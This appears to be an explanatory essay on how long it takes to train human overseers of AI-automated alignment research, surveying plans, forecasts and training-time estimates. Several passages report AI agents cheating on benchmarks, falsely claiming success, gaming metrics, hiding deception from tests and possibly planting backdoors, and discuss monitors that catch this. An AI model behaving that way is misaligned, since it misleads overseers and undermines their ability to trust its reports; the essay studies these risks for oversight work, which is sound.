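# Training time for alignment overseers and forecasts of automated research

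## What alignment overseers do and why their training time matters

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Several AI developers now plan to hand much of it to AI systems, but people would still have to choose what those systems investigate and judge whether the results are sound. An overseer is a person who can do both.

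Overseers have to learn the job, and nobody has measured well how long that takes. Meanwhile, AI developers and forecasters expect AI to take over the research, and eventually the judging too. Anyone who wants to train overseers or become one therefore has to compare how long it takes to train a competent overseer with how long that person will still have work to do.

### The plan to automate alignment research

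The plan goes back to OpenAI's August 2022 post *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They acknowledged that nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed a smaller goal, which was to build an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people can, align it well enough to use, and let it work on the rest of the problem. Human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing its work. They also warned that the least capable system that could help might already be too dangerous to use.

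In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date and four years to solve the core problems of alignment. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company recruited machine learning experts and did not require them to know anything about alignment. In an interview that month for AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he was particularly interested in people who had not worked on it much. The plan therefore relied on newcomers from the start, but the announcement gave no estimate of how long a newcomer needs to learn to tell good alignment work from bad.

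Other developers have since adopted the same approach. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that AI is speeding up AI development and safety research has to keep pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, as of October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour AI research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, while people remained central to the work.

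### Directing and judging

An invented case illustrates the two halves of an overseer's job. A developer finds that one of its models sometimes lies to users. For example, when a user asks whether it ran the tests on a piece of code, the model says yes, although its working notes show that it skipped them. An overseer assigns an AI agent to find a training method that stops the lying.

An overseer who wants an agent to remove a model's deception must turn that goal into a specific task. She has to decide what counts as deception, and any measure of it must separate lies from honest mistakes. She has to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that never lies because it answers every awkward question with "I can't say", which makes it useless. She has to choose which tests the agent may use while it works and which to keep back. Before all of this, she has to decide whether these lies are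 worth a month of effort, or whether she should worry more about a model that lies only when it expects nobody to check. Directing the agent means making these decisions, and much of it rests on research taste, the learned ability to tell which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing or believing.

Two days later the agent reports that the model's rate of lying has dropped from 20% to 1% and that its general abilities are intact. The agent concludes that its method has removed the deception. The overseer has two things to find out, and the first is whether the 1% figure is true. The agent may have let test questions leak into the training data, or tried forty methods and reported whichever scored best on the same test. She can settle most of that by rerunning the work on the tests she kept back.

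The other question is what the figure means, and rerunning the test does not help answer it. The model may have become honest, it may have learned to recognize the test questions, or it may have learned to keep its working notes consistent with its lies, so that the measure no longer finds a contradiction. All three would produce the 1% figure. To tell them apart, the overseer must first think of them and then order experiments whose results would differ depending on which is true. An overseer who never thinks of the third explanation will approve the result in good faith.

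The example is close to work that AI systems already do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten such failures, including deception. The best methods held up on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study also bears on directing agents. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Eight hours is a short time to develop a training method, but these results suggest that agents need little human help with proposing methods once someone has specified the problem.

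People had specified it, though. The researchers picked failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they contrast these with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues more generally that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising, and why. OpenAI staff describe a similar division of labour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who work on safety monitoring and on post-training (the later stages of a model's training) credited people with every idea they named for two recent models. Those are self-reports, and people may undercount help from a tool. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas.

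### Wentworth's argument against outsourcing

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a developer could not replace a trained overseer with an intelligent manager who buys alignment research from an AI, much as companies buy legal advice. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment for them would be like that client.

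He argues that a buyer who does not understand the work cannot say what she needs or tell whether her request makes sense. She also cannot pick a good supplier, because it takes some expertise to distinguish an expert from a confident fraud. The same problem arises with AI, where she selects a behaviour by prompting or training instead of choosing a supplier. If she rewards answers that look expert to her, she trains the system to look expert to her. Finally, she does not notice when the work has failed. This does the most damage, because people ordinarily fix a bad result by seeing what went wrong and trying again, and she does not see that anything went wrong.

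Wentworth illustrates this with a similar scene. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal computation and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that a prediction of likely text is no evidence of whether the plan is good.

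Wentworth allows that better software would help a little, but whoever designs it must already know which mistakes it should prevent. His remedy is for the buyer to learn alignment, and he adds that even partial knowledge is worth having. A boss who has thought about failures other than deception is more likely to catch the error, though still not likely enough for comfort. Wentworth doubts that anyone will soon be a full expert in aligning systems much smarter than people, so on his view every overseer will have only partial expertise. A training time therefore means little without a stated level of skill.

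The argument is an analogy supported by its author's expectations rather than measurements. An obvious difficulty is that people regularly buy expert work they could not do themselves, and much of it is fine.

### The reply that checking is easier than producing

Leike had already given the fullest version of that reply in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which argues that evaluating work is easier than generating it across a very wide range of activities. Spectators who could never play a sport professionally can see who is winning, and employers assess staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. His strongest example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it in total. Yet when the conference had two committees assess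 the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them on average, with both accepting one in sixteen and both rejecting nine in sixteen. Reviewers can also agree on a judgment that is wrong.

Leike himself limits the claim. Checking becomes much harder when the producer wants to hide a flaw. An AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know of the trick would miss it. Checking may also become harder when the reviewer can't run the work to see what happens. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum link to an earlier statement of Leike's plan, objected that no malice is needed, because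 optimising an AI for research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. When no experiment settles a question, checking may be only slightly easier than producing the work. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* gives the example of a 2021 debate in which two prominent alignment researchers disagreed about how quickly AI would take off and onlookers couldn't tell who was right.

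One strong objection is that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, then research by people is in trouble too, because whoever solved the problem could never convince anyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, grants much of this but argues that people who assess a colleague's work also know something about the colleague, above all that he or she is probably trying to get it right. They have much weaker grounds for believing that of an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

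The most important fact for training in Leike's example is that the reviewers were researchers themselves. Their years of practice let them each assess 1,000 hours of work in three hours. Leike may be right that evaluation is easier than generation, and Wentworth may also be right that an untrained buyer cannot do it. AI assistance might reduce the training needed. OpenAI found that critical comments written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, but ordinary readers can already judge summaries.

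### Three dates

Whether training an overseer is worthwhile depends on three dates. The competence date is when a trainee reaches a stated level of skill at directing and judging. The shortfall date is when AI systems first produce more alignment work, or harder work, than the available overseers can judge. The hand-off date is when people can justifiably trust AI to do the judging. The term "hand-off" comes from Carlsmith, who uses it for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe and good.

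The volume of work alone could cause the shortfall. At the ratio in Leike's example, 12 hours of review for 1,000 of writing, one full-time reviewer can keep up with about 83 full-time producers. Infobae reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. At that ratio, agent activity could grow about fifteenfold more before a researcher reviewing full time fell behind. But a conference review is a light check. If safety work needs one ten times as thorough, a reviewer can keep up with only about eight producers, which leaves little room for growth. An agent's working day is not equivalent to a person's, and these researchers do other things besides review, so these figures only illustrate how much depends on the depth of checking. Developers can delay the shortfall by training more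 overseers, giving them better tools, or slowing the agents down.

An AI system may do research at the level of the best human experts without being a trustworthy judge of research, so its safety may still depend on people who supervise it. Carlsmith thinks this could remain true even of systems well beyond human level. A system can produce good results now and then without being a reliable judge, because a judge also has to recognize bad results, including those written by copies of itself, which may share its blind spots or motives. Somebody also has to check that the judge is right, and on questions without a clear test, that means comparing its judgments with those of people who have good judgment.

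Early comparisons do not favour AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. The benchmark includes only pairs on which the raters felt strongly confident, so these should be the easier cases. However, a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

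Between the shortfall date and the hand-off date, AI produces alignment research that too few people can assess and that no AI can yet be trusted to assess. Overseers are most useful if they become competent before this period begins. Those who become competent during it are still useful, but after hand-off the job no longer exists. A trainee's useful years therefore run from the competence date to the hand-off date, and a developer under competitive pressure may cut them short by replacing human overseers with AI before it has good reason to trust the AI.

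## Which alignment work still needs a trained human judge

The training an overseer needs depends on what she has to judge. Checking that an agent ran an agreed test correctly takes far less training than deciding whether a large body of test results shows that a new model is safe to release. AI systems are also taking over these jobs at different speeds, so how long an overseer's training stays useful depends on which job she trained for.

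### How people check different kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check has a clear metric, and the main question is whether the number improved. Researchers who make AI more capable have many of these metrics, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Alignment researchers have some too, including how often a model flatters its users or exploits flaws in its tests. An overseer of this work looks at the score and checks that nobody got it by cheating.

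Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code, and the models became notably misaligned. Because no single number measures the quality of such an experiment, colleagues ask whether the researchers ran it well, whether their interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Then they test the predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work, because experiments keep correcting their ideas and mathematics sometimes provides a second check. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

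Conceptual research is the hardest to check because no experiment or proof is available when someone has to judge it, so people can only think about it and argue. It includes working out how an AI might come to deceive its developers before any model has done so, defining what an agent is, and choosing an overall safety strategy. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements are widespread and persistent, and it is the kind of research he worries most about automating.

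Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how its results can be checked, not by the kind of thinking involved. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't count because physicists could test it. A topic can also stop being conceptual. As models became more capable, researchers began running experiments on forms of deception that they could previously only theorize about. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. The objection doesn't undermine the definition, but it does matter for training. An overseer who checks an experiment still has to judge whether it measures what the experimenter thinks it measures, and she can't learn that from a score.

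Carlsmith has met people who think almost nothing matters for alignment except conceptual work, and others who think conceptual work is irrelevant. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to require a good deal of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, mainly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. That AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking research, including conceptual research. Even if this works, somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether the system is safe, and he considers that task partly conceptual.

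### Why AI-written research may hide more errors

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about that final judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer could become confident in a dangerous model even if AI agents are not secretly sabotaging the research.

A task is called crisp if experts can verify success and agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, which is sometimes harmless. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognize buses reliably. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They gave up the idea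 only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

The decisive test in alignment is whether a powerful model does something harmful once people rely on it, and nobody can run that test safely. Mistakes are therefore more dangerous than in physics, where researchers could be wrong for decades. Alignment researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internals. Deciding what the results show about the real system is itself a fuzzy task.

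In the early stages of automation, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep most of the important fuzzy tasks. Agents would run experiments and optimize metrics, while people would set research directions. People would also judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has improved or only learned to score well, whether the experiments cover enough ground, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The division isn't clean, because an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour also chooses which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and these small choices affect the larger judgments. Later, people would act more like a funding body reviewing its grantees' work, and agents would increasingly write the safety assessments as well.

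The paper gives five reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder for people to spot than a human researcher's. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. They produce far more research than people do, so reviewers have less time for each result and more trouble seeing how the results depend on one another. Finally, a method for aligning a much smarter system might rely on arguments that no person can follow.

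The paper's arguments for these reasons are stronger than its evidence. It cites tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, so the figures can't show that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

### How correlated evidence leads to overconfidence

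A developer can also reach the wrong conclusion when every paper reports its result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails, and a developer who treated them as independent will be far too confident.

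As a made-up example, suppose the developer starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers describes a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Ten passes then reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

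Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, every model passes every test. A scheming model then passes all ten tests with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 10%, and after ten passes the probability of scheming is still about 9%. The developer who assumed independence has underestimated that probability by a factor of about 90. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. To catch the mistake, an overseer has to notice that the papers share a theory and question it, which she is unlikely to do by checking them one at a time.

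One of several objections from readers was that the paper overrates the danger of false confidence. People who know that AI research contains plausible mistakes but can't tell where they are will trust all of it less, and millions of AI papers may persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. That seems right about careful readers, but a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to be less careful. An overseer who could separate the sound papers from the rest would also recover much of the lost value.

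Another reader, who works on verifying AI that controls physical systems, argued that part of the problem is easier than it sounds. Engineers in that field list the situations a system should handle and measure how many the tests covered, which turns part of a vague overall judgment into a number. The reader conceded that coverage doesn't measure whether a test is relevant to alignment or help anyone combine correlated results. A third reader recalled that analysts pricing bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis estimated how defaults were correlated using years in which house prices had only risen. Better calculations on the same data would probably not have revealed the problem.

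Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training judges, building better review tools and organizing structured deliberation, but they expect these measures to fall short because human judgment is limited. They would rather train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Both approaches still depend on good human judges for now. Unless researchers learn to predict when skill carries over, someone has to evaluate the hard task to find out whether it did. Dividing a problem also leaves some pieces on which experts disagree.

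### What agents achieved on ten measurable failures

The ten failures in the August 2026 experiment avoid most of these difficulties, because each already had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five benchmarks to improve on for each failure and kept another one hidden. They scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed share = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

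On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero, even if it improved the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

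Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and posted the result for the other agents to build on. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the paper with the code.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its changes closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.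 Both figures cover only the ten failures.

For comparison, the 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and a minimum of one, and each had written a paper on one of the failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before they beat the best human idea on each of the seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' best method was the top scorer among about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The participants may also not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive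 to develop a good idea. Still, the result is a reason for caution about training mainly to propose fixes.

The experiment provides much less evidence about judging. People did much of the judging in advance, when they chose and checked the benchmarks, although Chen and colleagues write in the blog version of the study that the benchmark, and not a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. The choice of benchmarks affected the outcome. When agents worked on only one, their improvements didn't generalize.

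The agents also needed supervision. An automated monitor flagged suspected cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might give it a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the agents also ran on Opus 4.8, which is the kind of shared weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and they weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

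Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An agent has nothing to optimize until somebody notices such a failure and works out how to measure it.

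### Estimates of which work AI will take over first

In March 2026, alignment researcher David Africa put rough dates on these differences in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He thinks AI takes over a task sooner when people can check the output easily, the task is well specified, results come quickly, training data is plentiful, and the work doesn't combine many fields. He sorted alignment work into four categories on this basis. His dates are one researcher's estimates, based on benchmark trends and reports from people at AI companies and research groups.

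**Specified execution** means carrying out a clearly described task, such as running a standard set of safety tests on a new model. Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this for most alignment work within 6 to 12 months, between September 2026 and March 2027. He thought well-defined mathematical work might lag by another 6 to 12 months. Progress since then has been in the direction he expected. The agents in the August experiment wrote and ran the code for 1,601 methods. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* lists writing code under human supervision among the parts of alignment research that AI has already taken over. But OpenAI estimated that in October its agents still couldn't finish most two- to four-hour research tasks alone. Those tasks probably include less clearly specified work, so the estimate neither confirms nor refutes Africa's timeline.

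**Open-ended technical work** means adapting known methods to a new question, such as working out what a feature inside a model represents. He gave no separate date for it, but he did extrapolate from measurements by METR, an organization that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. If that length kept doubling about every 129 days, he thought, AI could do open-ended empirical machine learning by mid-2027, though not a complete research cycle. METR can't yet confirm whether the trend has held, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

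In a more direct test in April, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents could do the open-ended work, but their score on small models was a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

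AI has progressed faster in mathematics than Africa's caution suggested. In March he cited a best score of 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* But these problems have definite answers, and they don't test whether an AI can decide which theorem about an oversight method is worth proving.

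**Formalization** means turning a vague concern into a precise question. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Formalizing it means defining it precisely enough to write a test that people can trust. He expected AI to help as a brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling people's productivity, but didn't expect a leap before September 2027. Three of the five research agendas he was considering had not yet found the right precise questions. He called the benchmark evidence on formalization thin, and the August experiment adds little to it because people had already formalized the ten failures.

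**Strategic judgment** means deciding which research matters and what a body of evidence implies, such as how far to trust a particular model. Africa expected AI to take this over last and gave no date, though he doubted that AI would replace much research taste before September 2027. Fable 5's weak score on the TASTE benchmark is consistent with that so far. He acknowledged that AI could acquire taste suddenly if it is mostly a product of reasoning and search. One person he cites thought that people's research opinions might be no better than AI's by the end of 2026, which he considered highly speculative.

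The importance of strategic judgment depends on whether developers can assemble a safety case from independent lines of evidence, which is still unresolved. If they can, people mainly have to weigh many empirical results. If they can't, somebody has to make a difficult overall judgment that no collection of smaller checks can replace. Bowkis and colleagues give a strong reason to expect that this overall judgment will be needed when the same family of agents produces most of the evidence.

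Carlsmith, Africa, and Bowkis and colleagues all expect the judgments that have no clear test to stay with people longest. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Africa draws on Carlsmith's views, and Bowkis and colleagues took inspiration from Carlsmith's plan and thank Africa for reviewing and discussing their paper.

### The overseer each kind of work needs

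None of these papers measures how much skill each kind of checking takes, so the levels in the table's last column are inferred from the methods of checking. AI assistance could lower some of these levels.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Level of overseer it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution, such as running a standard safety test | Compare the code with the instructions and rerun it | Someone who can run and debug machine learning experiments, with AI doing much of the checking |
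| Improving a known metric, such as a model's rate of flattery | Use hidden benchmarks, larger models and open-ended audits, and look for cheating | A researcher with experience of the failure, who can tell when a score has stopped tracking it |
| Open-ended empirical work, such as interpreting a feature inside a model | Think of rival explanations, test their predictions and repeat the result in other settings | A researcher who can run a project without supervision |
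| Formalization, such as defining deception for a test | Argue, look for counterexamples and run experiments where possible | A senior researcher who knows the problem well |
| Strategic judgment, such as an overall safety assessment | Trace shared assumptions and compare the conclusions of people who reasoned separately, since no safe final test exists | Several senior researchers with different backgrounds |

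## How many years it takes to train an overseer

Different overseers need different levels of skill, which take very different amounts of time to reach, and nobody seems to have measured these times well. The available figures come from a few experienced researchers describing their own careers or their students', and each assumes a different level of skill at the end of training. A proper measurement would follow newcomers for years and periodically test how well they judge research.

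### The first two months

Neel Nanda runs a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and has mentored about 50 people. In his advice to newcomers, last updated in September 2025, he recommends that people who can already program and know some machine learning spend at most a month on the basics. In that month they build a small language model from scratch and learn a few standard techniques for inspecting one, without putting off coding to read papers. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each to review what worked and what didn't. After that they move gradually to longer projects, still working in sprints of a week or two.

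On this schedule she begins serious research within about two months, though Nanda doesn't claim that she is good at it by then. He tells beginners to ignore research taste for now and to get their question from a mentor or by extending a published paper. At this point she has roughly the skill an overseer needs for specified execution.

The schedule is advice about when to move on, and it doesn't show how long Nanda's students took. He also considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. Someone learning to judge arguments about how a future model might deceive its developers has few of these advantages.

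### Wentworth's five years

John Wentworth, who argued that people can't outsource alignment research they don't understand, gives a much longer estimate for a higher level of skill. In *Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas* (Wentworth, 2022), he estimates that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to working on something plausibly useful, though he calls this an impression based on very limited data.

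Most of the five years goes into learning why the obvious ideas fail. Wentworth guesses that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior, and Wentworth himself started with one.

Wentworth's five-year estimate depends heavily on his opinions. Training an AI to help align AI is now more or less the plan at OpenAI and Anthropic. By Jan Leike's standard, a good engineer who joined his team in 2023 could have been useful within months. By Wentworth's standard, she might still have been working on her first bad idea. One commenter objected that proposals like this are reasonable research topics that people mistake for solutions. So the five years partly measure how long a newcomer takes to adopt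 Wentworth's view of the problem. The figure still matters for overseers, because people who have learned to find flaws in their own favourite plans are better able to find them in an agent's.

Wentworth thinks teaching can shorten the process a great deal. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. They looked for holes in one another's plans. They also spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day learning to predict what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, would say. Wentworth thought the median participant ended up proposing projects about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

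Taken literally, Wentworth's impression implies that one summer replaced three of the five years. The evidence is weak for so large an effect, because he was grading his own students soon after teaching them an idea he considers good, and he had no comparison group. He calls the impression very tentative and subjective.

Another commenter worried that newcomers who learn one senior person's objections early may stop looking for cases where the objections are wrong. This matters more for overseers than for most researchers, since an overall safety judgment needs people who reasoned independently. Wentworth answered that he gave his students little direct feedback for this reason, and designed the prediction exercise to help them keep his views separate from their own. When he disagreed with one former participant, the participant replied that his mental model of Wentworth had predicted exactly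 this.

Experience in a neighbouring field may also help. Wentworth spent about five years on problems close to alignment before turning to it, and he thinks this saved him three or four years. If he would otherwise have needed the usual five, he needed only one or two years on alignment itself, for a total of six or seven. He doesn't recommend this route for speed. Nanda, however, thinks research taste often carries over poorly from other fields and sometimes brings harmful habits with it. Both may be right, since Wentworth's earlier problems were close to alignment.

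### Doctorates and fast careers

The length of a doctorate is an obvious comparison, since universities have long trained researchers. A doctorate takes roughly three or four years in Britain and five or six in the United States. By the end, a student has completed original research under supervision and convinced examiners that it is sound, which is close to the level of a researcher who can run a project alone. But these durations also reflect coursework, teaching duties and how long the funding lasts, and nobody sets them by testing when the student's judgment became good enough.

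Some people go much faster, and Nanda is the best-documented example. He has only an undergraduate degree. According to the introduction to his 2023 AXRP interview, he did several research internships after Cambridge, worked at Anthropic with interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and then did independent research before joining DeepMind in early 2023. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the head of the team stepped down a few months after he arrived and he ended up in the job. At the time of that interview he was 26 and had been in the field for about four years, so he had perhaps two years of experience when he began to lead. He joked that the most important thing was not wasting five years on a doctorate.

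Nanda credits his speed mostly to luck. He entered interpretability when it was tiny and about to grow, and he points out that people in such a field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with skill. His rank after two years is therefore weak evidence about how fast judgment develops.

Selection makes the problem worse, because podcasts tend to interview people for whom the fast route worked, not those who skipped a doctorate, worked alone for two years and produced nothing. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, writes that seven of the 50 people Nanda mentored (14%) now work at major AI companies. All 50 had already won a place with a sought-after mentor. The other 43 may also be doing well, since several went into government and some probably didn't want a company job, but readers mostly hear about the seven.

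The 28 researchers who competed with Anthropic's agents had an average of two and a half years in the field. The study described them as experienced, which suggests that the field is young.

| Source | Level reached | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's advice to newcomers | Can run and interpret small interpretability experiments | Up to 2 months, after learning to program | A mentor's recommended schedule |
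| Participants in Chen and colleagues' study | Has written a paper on a specific alignment failure | 2.5 years in the field on average | Background of recruited researchers, some of whom reached the level earlier |
| Typical doctorate | Has completed original research under supervision | 3 to 6 years, depending on the country | Usual length of a degree, with no test of judgment |
| Wentworth, most newcomers | Works on something plausibly useful, by his standard | About 5 years | One researcher's impression |
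| Wentworth, after a summer's training | The same | About 2 further years (5 minus 3) | The trainer's impression of about a dozen selected students |
| Wentworth, his own path | The same | 6 to 7 years, including 5 on related problems | One person's recollection |
| Nanda's career | Leads a research team | About 2 years in the field | One exceptional case |

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in what the person can do at the end of training. Two to six years is a reasonable estimate for a researcher who can run a project without supervision, with the lower end for people who had unusual talent, timing or mentors. None of the figures directly covers a senior researcher, who can also set an agenda and mentor others. Training one presumably takes longer, because it requires additional skills, but any number would be a guess.

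### Why judgment is slow to learn

Olah (2021) explains in *Research Taste Exercises* why the later stages take years. The only full test of a research idea is to carry it out, which often takes months. A researcher therefore learns whether she chose a good problem only a few times a year, so her judgment improves slowly.

Nanda sorts research skills by their feedback loops, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. This may take minutes for debugging code or reading a graph, hours to days for choosing an experiment, and months or years for choosing a problem or a strategy. He advises people to learn the skills with the shortest loops first. He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which starts out bad and needs many varied examples. A trainee sees thousands of bugs in a year but only a handful of finished projects. Nanda also finds that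 people usually become confident in their research ideas well before the ideas are good.

Olah and Nanda use "research taste" a little differently. Olah means roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda includes every open-ended decision in a project, such as whether a strange result deserves a closer look or whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations. An overseer who judges an agent's experiment mostly needs to make these smaller decisions, and she gets feedback on them sooner. She can probably learn to judge a single experiment sooner than she can learn to choose a research agenda, even if she works equally hard at both.

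Small differences in taste compound over a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project succeeds only if the researcher gets five decisions of taste right. A researcher who is right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of projects, while one who is right 70% of the time succeeds in 17%. A supervisor who is only somewhat better than her student at each decision can therefore seem far better overall.

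Olah's point leads to a simple formula. If a verdict means learning whether one project-level decision was right, then

training time = verdicts needed ÷ verdicts per year

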